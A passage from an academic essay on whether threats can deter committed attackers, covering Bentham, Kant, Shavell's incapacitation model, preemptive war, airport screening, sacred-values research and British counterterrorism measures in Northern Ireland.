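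Davis and Jenkins reply that a government can at least stop families from profiting. When they wrote, Palestinian attackers could expect their families to receive money and honour. Stopping the money removes a reason to attack and leaves the family no worse off than if the attack had never happened. Davis and Jenkins would also consider withholding privileges such as travel, which they admit may be unfair, though much less so than violence. Withholding privileges is harder to defend, because a woman who loses her right to travel is still being punished for what her brother did. If she hid his explosives, the state can punish her for that instead.

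### Attackers with nobody behind them

A lone attacker has no financiers, recruiters or hosts to threaten. He may care about a movement, but the movement does not control him. If the state punishes it for what he does, its other members learn that restraint will not protect them. Proponents can reply that large attacks usually take many people, so someone working alone is likely to do less damage. They can also rely on denial, which Trager and Zagorcheva think can help against every kind of group.

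Threatening the cause does not deter the believer either, or the preacher whose rule is to preach whenever she can. The governor could threaten the landlord who rents her a hall and the printer who makes her leaflets, and both might give in. She would then preach in the street, without a landlord or printer for him to threaten.

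## The view that they must be stopped, not threatened

The third view is that governments should stop trying to influence what committed people choose and instead take away their weapons, opportunities or freedom, because this is the only reliable way to deal with them. For example, when the governor runs out of people to threaten, he can still put the preacher in a cell, where nobody hears her sermons.

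Whether a threat works depends on what the agent values, believes and expects. A government often gets one of these wrong, and it may not find out until an attack happens. Physical prevention doesn't depend on any of them. In the model of the choice, the temptation is *q* × *b*, so if *q* is zero, there is no temptation however large *b* is. A government would need different threats to deter a rebel, a nationalist and a would-be martyr, but it can seize their explosives without knowing which of them it is dealing with.

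Bentham already separated the two methods in a note to *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his *Introduction*. He says that punishment can control an offender either through his will or through his physical power. He called the second *disablement*, which is now usually called *incapacitation*.

### Punishing people whom no threat could have stopped

Bentham thought all punishment is an evil in itself, so a state should inflict it only to prevent something worse. He thought it prevents nothing when the offenders are small children, the insane, or people who do not know what they are doing. He also included people who are sane and well informed but expect something so bad if they obey the law that the penalty for breaking it "cannot appear greater". His examples are a natural danger and a threat from somebody else.

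The apprentice who feared hell more than the gallows seems to belong here too. Bentham saw the resemblance and admitted that religion or the love of reputation can outweigh any punishment a legislator is able or willing to apply. He still would not exempt such people from punishment, because the force of these motives varies from place to place and a court cannot find out how strong they were in a particular defendant.

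Bentham excuses the madman because no threat could have influenced him, so punishing him would cause pain for nothing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that this does not follow, because punishing the madman could help to deter other people. Some sane people risk a crime because they hope to pass for mad if caught, and a law without exemptions might deter them. The lawyer Glanville Williams had argued that scientific tests can pick out the insane, so exempting them encourages nobody else. Hart answered that false pleas of insanity sometimes succeed because they are hard to disprove. Sincere religious conviction is even harder to test for, so Hart's point applies with more force to martyrs.

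Hart did not want to punish the insane. He thought excuses let people decide by their own choices whether the law will punish them, and that this protection is worth having even if it makes threats less effective. His principle does not excuse the committed offender, who knew the penalty and chose to risk it. But it is a serious objection to locking people up before they have done anything, because someone the police detain on a forecast could not have stayed free by obeying the law.

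### The man on the plank

In *The Science of Right*, Kant describes a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another man off a plank. Kant says that no criminal law could impose the death penalty on him, because the threat would have no effect when drowning is certain and execution is not. If the man thinks his chance of death is 0.5 if he pushes (*p*) and 1 if he doesn't (*r*), the law gives him no reason to hold back. Even certain execution would only raise the deterrent to zero, and he would at least live until the trial.

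Kant still thought the killing was unlawful. He held that the man is guilty but that the court must not punish him, and he accused jurists of confusing the two. Klimchuk (2002), in *Necessity, Deterrence, and Standing*, finds it surprising that Bentham and Kant both think such a person deserves an acquittal, and for the same reason.

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads Kant's argument as a point about the logic of threats: a deterrent has to be both worse and more certain than the danger the person already faces. S. E. Marshall, in *Life or Death on a Plank* (2005), objects that being hanged for murder might be worse than drowning because it is more shameful. Ripstein answers that the law cannot presuppose that people care about honour. That is true, but some people do care, so the threat might, oddly, work on a sailor who values his honour more than his life, though it is useless against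 one who fears death above everything.

The plank case doesn't support locking the man up either. Back on land he is no more dangerous than anyone else, since he is unlikely to face that situation again. Whether the state has to confine someone depends on what he would do if he were free, and showing that a threat could not have stopped him once is not enough to establish that.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

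Economists met the same problem in accident law. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a firm *judgment proof* if it cannot fully pay the damages a court orders. Suppose a firm with assets of $1 million stores chemicals, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 million of harm. A safer tank costing $150,000 would halve that chance. The tank would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, but the firm can lose no more than its $1 million, so the tank saves it only $50,000 in expected damages. The firm does not buy the tank, and doubling the damages would change nothing, because its assets limit the threat just as the rebel's life did.

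Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between making firms pay for harm afterwards and imposing safety rules beforehand. Rules have the advantage if firms might be unable to pay or might never be sued, and liability does if firms know much more about their risks than the regulator does. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* recommends using both in most cases, because regulators lack information and liability is often too weak.

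A rule also needs enforcement, but the penalty can be much smaller. If inspectors visit half of all firms and fine those without the safer tank $400,000, the expected fine is $200,000, which is more than the tank costs and which the firm could pay. A bomber would ignore the fine, but the same approach applies to the shop that sells him chemicals, because its owner can lose his licence.

Another remedy is to keep out anyone who could not pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring firms to hold enough assets or insurance can improve their decisions, but may also exclude some poorer firms that ought to be operating. Rules imposed beforehand usually have this drawback, because they also restrict people who would have done no harm.

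### When confinement is worth its cost

Shavell also worked out when a state should imprison someone it cannot deter. In *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (2014), people live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. The offender gains *b* from a crime, which does harm *h*. Each period in prison is a loss of *d* to him and costs the state *k*. If the police catch him for his first crime and the state holds him for both periods, this prevents his second crime. Confinement is then worth its cost if

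2 × (*d* + *k*) < *h* − *b*

Suppose an arsonist gains 50 from each fire. Each period in prison is a loss of 20 to him and costs the state 5. Shavell would call him undeterrable, because even in two periods he would lose only 40, less than he gains from one fire. (He might put off his first fire if he were nearly certain to be caught, but here the police catch only one arsonist in five.) Confining him for both periods means a total loss of 2 × (20 + 5), or 50. If a fire does harm of 150, preventing one is worth 150 minus his gain of 50, or 100, so the state should confine him. If a fire does harm of only 90, preventing one is worth 40, less than the loss from confining him, so the state should let him go.

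The formula counts the arsonist's enjoyment as a benefit to society, which Stigler thought absurd for crimes like this. If that enjoyment is left out, preventing the smaller fire is worth 90, and confinement becomes worthwhile.

Deterrence works only if the chance of capture is high enough, but incapacitation has some effect however low that chance is, because an arsonist in prison is not setting fires. Shavell concludes that it can even be right to confine people the state could have deterred, if deterring them would require too many police.

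In the formula, the prisoner's suffering, *d*, is a cost. A state that wants to deter needs prison to be unpleasant, but one that only wants to prevent the prisoner's next crime gains nothing from making it so. This fits Radbruch's proposal to hold conviction offenders in custody without dishonour.

When confinement is not worth its cost, the best policy in Shavell's model is to leave undeterrable people unpunished, as Bentham would. Hart's objection does not apply to the model, because everyone in it is identical and there is nobody else to deter. A real state would also have to count the deterrent effect on other people, which could justify imprisoning the arsonist even when his fires are small.

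Shavell mentions the economist Isaac Ehrlich's objection that new car thieves may replace the ones the police lock up, because people still want stolen cars. An armed movement may replace its captured bombers in the same way. The model also assumes that the offender survives his first crime, but a suicide attacker doesn't, so the state has to stop him before he has done anything.

### Striking first

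President George W. Bush made this argument in a speech at West Point in June 2002. He said that deterrence and containment still applied in some cases, but that the promise of massive retaliation meant nothing against terrorist networks with "no nation or citizens to defend". He also said that dictators might secretly give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, and that waiting for such threats to develop fully would mean waiting too long.

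The *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 added a legal argument for striking first. International law had long allowed a country to do so against an imminent attack, which lawyers usually judged by visible signs such as armies mobilising. Because terrorists give no such signs, the strategy proposed adapting the idea of imminence to allow action even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Strategists usually call a strike on an enemy who is about to attack *pre-emption*, and a strike on a danger that may develop later *prevention*. The document used *pre-emption* for much of what they would call prevention.

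The strategy also held that the case for acting grows with the size of the threat. Suppose a hidden weapon would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 in 50 chance of being used. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, so a raid that would destroy the weapon but kill 200 people looks justified, even on evidence too weak to convict anyone in court. Even if Trager and Zagorcheva are right that states can deter most terrorist groups, a defender of the strategy could still worry about the few they can't deter, since a single group might be enough to carry out such an attack.

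### Airport screening

A government can also practise denial without identifying the attackers in advance. From January 1973, American airports had to screen every passenger and every piece of hand luggage. William Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, estimated that without screening, and with the chance of catching hijackers still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings over the next four years than the 11 that occurred. He put the cost of screening at about $3 million to $9 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time.

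Some of the fall in hijackings had other causes. Landes found that they also declined as capture became more likely and sentences longer, an effect of ordinary deterrence. In early 1973, Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, agreed with the United States to prosecute or return them.

In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero studied hijacking attempts around the world. They too found fewer new attempts after airports introduced metal detectors and police at checkpoints. But when they separated hijackers by motive, they found that the policies had significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. This is a problem for the third view, because the people whom screening kept off planes were mostly those whom threats could also deter. However, there were fewer terrorist hijackings, which makes a change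 in their number harder to detect.

Attackers can also choose another target. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but were followed by more hostage-taking of other kinds. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on the buildings fell and assassinations rose.

Suppose the rebel values a successful hijacking at 300 and a successful kidnapping at 200. Before screening, she gives a hijacking a 0.8 chance of success and a kidnapping 0.5, so they are worth 240 and 100 to her and she hijacks a plane. Screening cuts the hijacking's chance of success to 0.2. It is now worth only 60 to her, so she kidnaps a diplomat instead. That is still an improvement if the kidnapping does less harm than the hijacking would have, as is usually the case. But she is less likely to give up than a man who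 only wanted ransom money, who might have gone home, because she still wants what the hijacking was meant to achieve.

### The few who would destroy everything

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would happen if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Most people would never use one, but he thinks any large population includes some who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls them the *apocalyptic residual*.

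Even a very small number of undeterred people would be enough to make an attack likely. One person in a hundred million is about 80 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of destroying a city in a given year. The chance of a year without an attack is then 0.9 to the power of 80, or about 1 in 4,600. If persuasion and threats dissuaded nine-tenths of them, eight would be left, and an attack that year would still be more likely than not.

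Bostrom concludes that to survive such a discovery, civilisation would need either extremely effective preventive policing or a way to keep the technology or its materials out of people's hands. He describes one version of this policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. He does not recommend this outright, and he recognises how useful it would be to a tyrant.

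His argument shows that no system of threats could be good enough in that world, but not that we live in it. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can produce, so governments can guard the material without watching everyone else. The argument would apply to any equally destructive weapon that needed only materials that are impossible to control.

### Locking up the wrong people

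Shavell's basic model assumes that the state never imprisons anyone by mistake. This is a big assumption when the state has to act before the crime. If 100 people in a country of 10 million would carry out an attack, a test that identifies 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 99 attackers and 99,999 harmless people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is dangerous.

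If confining each person costs 50, as with the arsonist, preventing an attack would have to be worth about 50,000 to justify confining everyone the test flags. If the test wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 10,000, preventing an attack would have to be worth about 555. Police can do better by starting from evidence. If they apply the original test only to 1,000 people who have tried to buy explosives, and all 100 attackers are among them, it flags 99 attackers and 9 harmless people.

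The arithmetic sets no upper limit on how many innocent people a state may detain. By this reasoning, preventing a bad enough attack would justify confining all 100,000, and people who cite nuclear weapons in this argument are talking about harm on that scale. Anyone who agrees with Starkie will reject such detention whatever the total is, as will anyone who shares Hart's view that people should be able to stay out of prison by obeying the law.

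States make this mistake about each other too. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. American inspectors searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles. The calculation about the hidden weapon would have justified an invasion even if the chance of finding such weapons was small, but it was based on 200 deaths, and the war killed many times that number.

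### Frightening people who would have refrained

A policy of acting on suspicion can weaken deterrence just as the careless customs officers did, by making restraint less safe. A government that has refrained from building a forbidden weapon may build it once a great power announces that it will strike on weaker evidence. If the government also thinks the weapon would make an invasion less likely, it has even more reason to hurry.

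In April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry said the war in Iraq showed that accepting inspections does not prevent an attack. This may have been an excuse, because North Korea had already announced in January that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Those talks gave Libya some reason to expect better treatment if it complied, whereas announcing that one will strike on suspicion gives a state no such reason.

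Governments can reduce this danger by acting on what people do instead of who they are. If the police arrest those who buy detonators and leave alone those who merely share the bombers' religion, someone who refrains from violence can still expect to be safe. Denial creates less of this fear than detention or invasion. A reinforced cockpit door, for instance, does nothing to a passenger who stays in his seat, so it gives him no new reason to attack.

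## The view that threats harden sacred commitments

In the model of the choice, a threat changes what the agent expects to lose but not *b*, the value of success. Some psychologists and anthropologists think this is wrong when the thing at stake is sacred, because a threat or an offer of money can make people value it more.

Suppose a government wants to build a road through a village burial ground, and a farmer is thinking of wrecking the machines. He values stopping the road at 40 and thinks sabotage has a 0.5 chance of stopping it, so the temptation is 20. The penalty would be a loss of 50 to him, and he thinks he has a 0.5 chance of suffering it if he acts and none if he doesn't. The deterrent is therefore 25, which exceeds the temptation, so he stays at home. The government then doubles the penalty to be safe, which raises the deterrent to 50. But the attempt to frighten him away from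 his ancestors' graves makes the farmer so angry that he now values stopping the road at 120. This raises the temptation to 60, which exceeds the new deterrent, so he wrecks the machines.

He still dislikes the penalty, unlike the would-be martyr. The lighter threat was working, and the government ruined it by making it heavier.

### Values that people refuse to price

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. Exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as selling a vote or a baby, is called a *taboo trade-off*. People may find it hard to compare apples with oranges, but they feel no shame in doing it. A father, however, fails as a father just by working out how much money he would take for his daughter.

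Tetlock and colleagues predicted that merely considering such a trade would make people feel tainted, and more so the longer they considered it. To recover, people would get angry at whoever proposed it and act to reaffirm their own loyalties, which the psychologists call *moral cleansing*. In two experiments, people responded to taboo trade-offs with outrage and cleansing.

A threat also proposes a trade, since the governor who tells the believer to renounce her faith or die is offering to spare her life in exchange for it. If she hesitates, she may afterwards want to prove to herself and her congregation that she would never trade her faith, perhaps by defying him more loudly than she had planned. This is an inference from experiments about money, but it explains how a threat could strengthen a commitment. Lexical priority alone does not explain that strengthening, because the nationalist's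 ranking stays the same whatever anyone threatens.

Related research concerns *protected values*, which people also refuse to trade. Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed in *Protected Values* that these values come from rules about action, because people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results. People with a protected value for forests say that one should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. Baron and Leshner (2000) add in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that such people tend to think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and are especially reluctant to destroy one forest to save others. These people resemble the believer, who would not renounce her faith even to spare ten others from having to renounce theirs.

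### Paying people to give up what is sacred

The best-known evidence that payments backfire comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises they were asked about. The study classed respondents as absolutists if they rejected a compromise however much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

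Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. Two of the sets were:

| Version | Put to settlers | Put to refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees; there are two states | Palestinians give up the right to return to their homes in Israel; there are two states |
| Basic deal plus payment | The United States also gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and the European Union also give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
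| Basic deal plus symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel also gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to offer no material benefit. The basic deal offered to settlers already kept refugees out of Israel, so the settlers gained nothing practical when the Palestinians gave up the claim as well.

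Payments made the non-absolutists less hostile to a deal, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, they increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger among the students by 48 per cent, the odds of intense support for violence among the settlers by 75 per cent, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack by 48 per cent. If a quarter of the students would have been intensely angry at the basic deal, a symbolic concession would have reduced that to about 15 per cent. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would bring peace, so people were not simply treating them as a sign that the other side would keep its word.

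This is good evidence that some people do not simply put a high price on a sacred value. If they did, an offer below that price should not make them angrier. But the measure of support for violence relied partly on respondents' predictions of what their own side would do, which is different from being willing to fight. The deals were also hypothetical, and nobody threatened the participants.

Some versions came closer to a threat by offering one side a life free from the other side's violence instead of money. Absolutists reacted as badly to these offers as they did to payments. Compellence also involves a promise to stop hurting people if they give in, so this result is a reason to doubt that bombing absolutists will make them settle.

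### The devoted actor

The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges combine sacred values with *identity fusion*, a feeling of oneness with a group. Researchers measure fusion by asking people to choose from pictures in which a small circle represents them, a large one represents the group, and the overlap varies. Those who choose complete overlap count as fused. A *devoted actor* is fused with a group and shares a sacred value with it. According to Atran and Ginges, devoted actors will make the greatest sacrifices, and decide to do so without weighing what they are likely to lose or gain.

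In *The devoted actor's will to fight*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2017) tested this among soldiers who had just fought the Islamic State (ISIS) at Kudilah, a village in northern Iraq. In early 2016 they interviewed 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of the Kurdish regional government), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. They asked each man whether, for any of his sacred values, he would die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. Each yes counted for one point out of five. The Peshmerga averaged 2.56, the Kurds in the army 1.82 and the militiamen 1.70.

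The men then had to imagine that a group they were fused with had abandoned a sacred value, and choose between the group and the value. Fifty-nine per cent chose at least one value over their families. These men scored roughly one standard deviation higher on the sacrifice scale than the others, a large difference.

The researchers also asked the men how strong each side was physically, in manpower and weapons, and spiritually, in conviction. Men who thought their own side had the spiritual advantage over ISIS were willing to sacrifice more (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation with physical advantage was 0.20 and not statistically reliable. If this is right, a show of superior weapons will do little to discourage such fighters. But with so few men, the gap between 0.40 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance. The sacrifice scale was also rough, because the men's answers to its questions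 were only weakly related (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.55).

Larger online studies in Spain gave similar but much weaker results. In one of them, 311 people compared Spaniards with ISIS, and again only the spiritual difference predicted willingness to sacrifice, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation.

Another study repeated the choice between group and value with 545 people who were all fused with a group and held a sacred value. Among those fused with their families, only 22 per cent put the value first. They averaged 2.81 on a 0-to-6 scale of willingness to sacrifice for the value, against 2.11 for those who put their families first. About a third of those who chose the value over their families had named love as the value, so they do not represent militants well.

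The Spanish study most relevant to threats had 816 participants. Half wrote about the 2004 Madrid train bombings and half about something unrelated. The people most willing to sacrifice for democracy were those who were fused with Spain, held democracy sacred and had written about the bombings. This combined effect explained about 2 per cent of the variation. It rests on few people, since only 22 per cent were fused with Spain and 24 per cent held democracy sacred. Being reminded of an attack also differs from facing a penalty that one can avoid by complying. Still, the result suggests that a threat to the group can increase devotion, and punishing a whole community to influence some of its members could have that effect.

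Two further experiments in the same research produced a result that favours threateners. The researchers led some Spaniards to see ISIS as spiritually strong, and these participants were the least willing to make sacrifices against it. A reputation for devotion may therefore frighten opponents who are not devoted, as it did the governor who left the preachers alone.

### Do punishments harden people too?

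*What Sustains Wars* (Atran 2025) reports a survey of 500 Gazans in January 2025, after 15 months of war. About a fifth were fused with Palestine and held rule by Islamic law sacred, and they expressed the most willingness to fight and die for it. In Taiwan in 2025, 49 per cent of 613 reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an invasion were fused with Taiwan and held democracy sacred. Both surveys found the expected combination of fusion and sacred values. But a single survey cannot show whether the war made Gazans more devoted, because it didn't measure how devoted the same people were before the war.

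His other evidence on punishment is mixed. He says international sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme increased support for it as a sacred mission, but only among a minority of Iranians, mostly rural, religious supporters of the government. A state could harden that minority and still persuade the majority to give way. In brain-imaging experiments, Atran's group also found that people who felt socially excluded began to treat some previously non-sacred values as sacred. Exclusion is a kind of penalty, so this is one of the few experimental results that directly support hardening.

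Beccaria expected imprisonment to weaken fanaticism. Atran's colleagues ran a rough test of this in 35 Spanish prisons by asking inmates how close they had felt to their group and its values when they were sentenced and how close they felt now, nearly five years later on average. Members of Latino gangs and other criminal bands felt less close to their groups than before. Convicted jihadists did not, and Muslims imprisoned for ordinary crimes felt closer to other Muslims. If the jihadists remember correctly, prison neither weakened nor hardened their commitment, which counts against Beccaria's argument.

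There is also evidence that warnings about losses can soften people. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* tested messages on Israelis and found that information about what they would lose from the conflict influenced them more than information about what they would gain from peace. The messages did not work equally well on everyone, but a concrete warning that the conflict endangered Israeli democracy could change the minds of non-religious Israelis. This fits the advice to threaten what people value, although the message was a warning in Schelling's sense rather than a threat, since nobody was proposing to take democracy away if they refused.

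Material benefits can also help. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians evaluated 256 possible deals, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals combined practical improvements, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. This shows that people can exaggerate how much of a conflict is about sacred values. It does not contradict Ginges and colleagues, because a population can favour a deal overall while its absolutists are furious about it.

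### Suicide attackers as members of a club

Some economists explain suicide attacks by assuming that the people involved still weigh what they stand to gain and lose. Laurence Iannaccone, an economist who studies religion, argued in the 1990s that strict sects make odd demands on their members to keep out people who want the benefits of belonging without contributing. A sect that runs schools and looks after the sick attracts such people, but if it also requires years of religious study or a strange way of dressing, only those who are serious about belonging will join.

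Eli Berman and David Laitin applied this to militant groups in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (2008). A planned bombing can fail if one member sells the plan to the police, and the police will pay more to protect a more valuable target. Groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah provide schools, clinics and welfare where the state provides little, so a member who betrays them risks his family's access to these services. The sacrifices these groups demand have also screened out those most likely to defect. Berman and Laitin found that groups providing such services were deadlier and used suicide attacks more. They also found that groups chose suicide attacks mainly against well-defended targets, as one would expect of groups that weigh losses against gains.

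These benefits are of little use to the bomber once he is dead, though his family may keep them. Iannaccone argued in *The Market for Martyrs* (2006) that there have always been people willing to die for a cause, but that groups able and willing to use them are rare. He therefore expected little from deterring individual volunteers, because a group can recruit others. He favored making it harder for such groups to form and to benefit from attacks.

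The economists and Atran may be explaining different people, since a leader can choose targets coolly and send a devoted actor to attack them. The advice from the two sides seems to conflict more. Berman and Laitin's theory suggests that governments should offer better schools and clinics than the militants do, while Atran warns that trying to buy people off could backfire. But patients can use a clinic that treats everyone without giving up anything sacred. They face a taboo trade-off only if the government demands that they renounce the cause first. One could test this by opening some clinics with that condition and some without it, and comparing how support for the militants changes nearby.

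### How firm are the refusals?

People who say that no benefit could justify violating a value may not have thought about it very hard. Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 50 students in Philadelphia about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or removing dying patients' organs without consent. On average, the students said that 57 per cent of the acts were unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make each of these acts acceptable. They thought of such benefits for about half of the acts, and could then change their original answers.

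Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge, but in this experiment the students changed only about a tenth of their protected answers. Later experiments give the conclusion more support. People expressed fewer protected values when the harm was small or unlikely, and they resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved other conflicts. Negotiators can work with someone who will accept a small enough risk to a forest, as they can with the believer who would sign an ambiguous oath.

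Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, contrast such studies of self-recruited American students with their own random surveys of people involved in a real conflict. The contrast is fair, because a student can give up an opinion about tuna fishing without losing friends. But the surveys have their own weakness, because respondents lose nothing by refusing an imaginary billion dollars. Tetlock and colleagues warn that what a community declares about its sacred values may differ from what its members do.

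Atran replies that his group has studied actual behaviour. In some experiments, people refused real money to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on paper they could then burn. At Kudilah, about half the men had been wounded, and the wounded men expressed more willingness to sacrifice than the others. This connects what the men said to what they had done, though a wound depends partly on luck and may change how a man feels about the cause.

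Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005 was a harder test. Atran reports that when his team described the compensation the government was offering, settlers became more willing to use violence against it. That August, soldiers and police removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in roughly a week. Many resisted, but few people were seriously hurt. Stated willingness to use violence was therefore a poor guide to what most people did, although two Israelis who wanted to stop the withdrawal shot and killed eight Arabs outside Gaza.

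A better test would ask people whether a value is sacred to them before they face a real offer or penalty, and then record what they do. Governments that offer amnesties to militants, or compensation to people they are about to move, could let researchers do this. If people who called the value sacred accepted at the same rate as everyone else, that would be strong evidence against the idea that they refuse to weigh it against material gains and losses. If larger offers and heavier penalties made them fight harder, Atran and Ginges would be right about the cases that matter most.

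### Symbolic concessions

Atran and his colleagues propose offering absolutists something sacred in return, such as an apology or recognition of a right. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, refused when Atran asked him about a peace deal without a right of return, and became angry when Atran added American aid to the deal. But he called an Israeli apology for 1948 important "as a beginning", and insisted that something also had to be done about the lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu was open to a deal if the Palestinians recognised Israel's right to exist, but said they would have to show they meant it, for instance by changing their textbooks.

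Each side's concession may be the one its own absolutists cannot bear to make. In one of the 2007 experiments, settlers considered a deal in which Israel recognised the legitimacy of the refugees' right to return without letting them in. In another, refugees considered a deal in which Palestinians recognised the Jewish people's right to Israel. The symbolic version of each deal added a concession from the other side, roughly the one that the other group's basic deal demanded, so the two symbolic versions were almost the same exchange. Since absolutists on both sides objected less when the other side also gave up something sacred, the two recognitions would probably have to happen at the same time.

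Absolutists were less angry, but many still opposed the deals. Leaders may also tell a visiting researcher conciliatory things they would never say in public, and Atran allows that some may have been posturing. If calling a demand sacred becomes a reliable way to win symbolic concessions, people will claim that more of their demands are sacred. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators already do this as a ploy.

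Before threatening anyone, the minister who wants the road could still apologise to the village, admit that the burial ground is sacred, and ask the elders to rebury the dead somewhere they choose. That might keep the farmer at home if he was angry about the government's contempt. If he believes that nobody may ever disturb the graves, he will accept the apology and still ask the minister to move the road.

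## Does harsher punishment reduce committed violence?

The farmer near the burial ground wrecked the machines because the government had doubled the penalty. The main factual dispute between people who want to target threats better and people who think threats backfire is whether harsher penalties have this effect in practice. Most of the evidence comes from Northern Ireland and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

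The effect of harsher punishment on violence is hard to measure because governments punish most where and when violence is worst. If an army demolishes twenty houses a month in a town that sends out many bombers and none in a quiet town, demolitions and bombings will be correlated across towns even if every demolition prevents an attack. Following one town over time can make punishment look more effective than it is, because harsh measures tend to follow an unusually violent month, and the next month is usually less violent whatever the government does.

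### How punishment can cause more attacks

Suppose 50 militants live in a town, and soldiers detain 20 of them along with 400 people who have done nothing. If one in ten of the 400 joins the militants after release, the movement loses 20 members and gains 40. The sweep weakens the movement only if fewer than one in twenty join.

*Backlash* occurs when a punishment increases the conduct it was meant to reduce. It can happen without a wish for revenge. A young man whom the soldiers may detain even if he doesn't join the movement has less to lose by joining, because *r* has moved closer to *p*. If the movement has been telling him that the government treats everyone like him as an enemy, he now has some reason to believe it and may value the cause more. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, give two more explanations from criminology. People who have been in prison may come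 to think of themselves as outlaws and live that way, and people who think the authorities have no right to punish them may break the law out of defiance.

Some movements want the government to overreact. Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, call this strategy *provocation*. The attackers try to draw the state into indiscriminate violence, which radicalises the population and leads it to support them. Kydd and Walter think al-Qaida hoped the attacks of 11 September 2001 would provoke an American military response that would mobilise Muslims around the world.

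Such a movement gains from the state's punishment, much as a would-be martyr gains from execution. The leader in the town has 20 more members after the sweep than before it, so the threat of another sweep encourages him, even if he is afraid of prison, as long as he expects the soldiers to catch somebody else.

### Six British measures in Northern Ireland

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) tests whether six measures that Britain used against republicans between 1969 and 1992 reduced violence (deterrence) or increased it (backlash). Republicans wanted Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and join the rest of Ireland, and their main armed group was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA). The paper uses a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each measure raised or lowered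 the risk of another attack at any given moment.

| Measure | What the British did | Risk of new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls curfew, 1970 | Confined people in a Catholic part of Belfast to their homes for 36 hours and searched for weapons | No clear change |
| Internment, 1971–75 | Detained nearly 2,000 suspects without trial | Rose |
| Operation Motorman, 1972 | Sent over 30,000 troops to retake areas the IRA controlled | Fell |
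| Criminalisation and Ulsterisation, from the mid-1970s | Treated jailed militants as ordinary criminals and made local police responsible for security | Rose |
| Loughall, 1987 | Ambushed and killed eight IRA men who were attacking a police station | No clear change |
| Gibraltar, 1988 | Shot dead three unarmed IRA members | Rose |

Internment looks like the sweep in the imaginary town. The army worked from poor intelligence, and almost everyone it arrested in the first raids was Catholic. Many had nothing to do with the IRA. Irish Echo's *Internment and its calamitous fallout* reports that 31 people died in the conflict in 1971 before internment began on 9 August, another 35 by the end of that month, and 150 more by the end of the year. But violence was already rising that summer, and there were other events in the same period, such as the shooting in January 1972, when soldiers killed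 13 people at a march against internment. It is hard to say how many later attacks were a response to internment and how many to the shooting.

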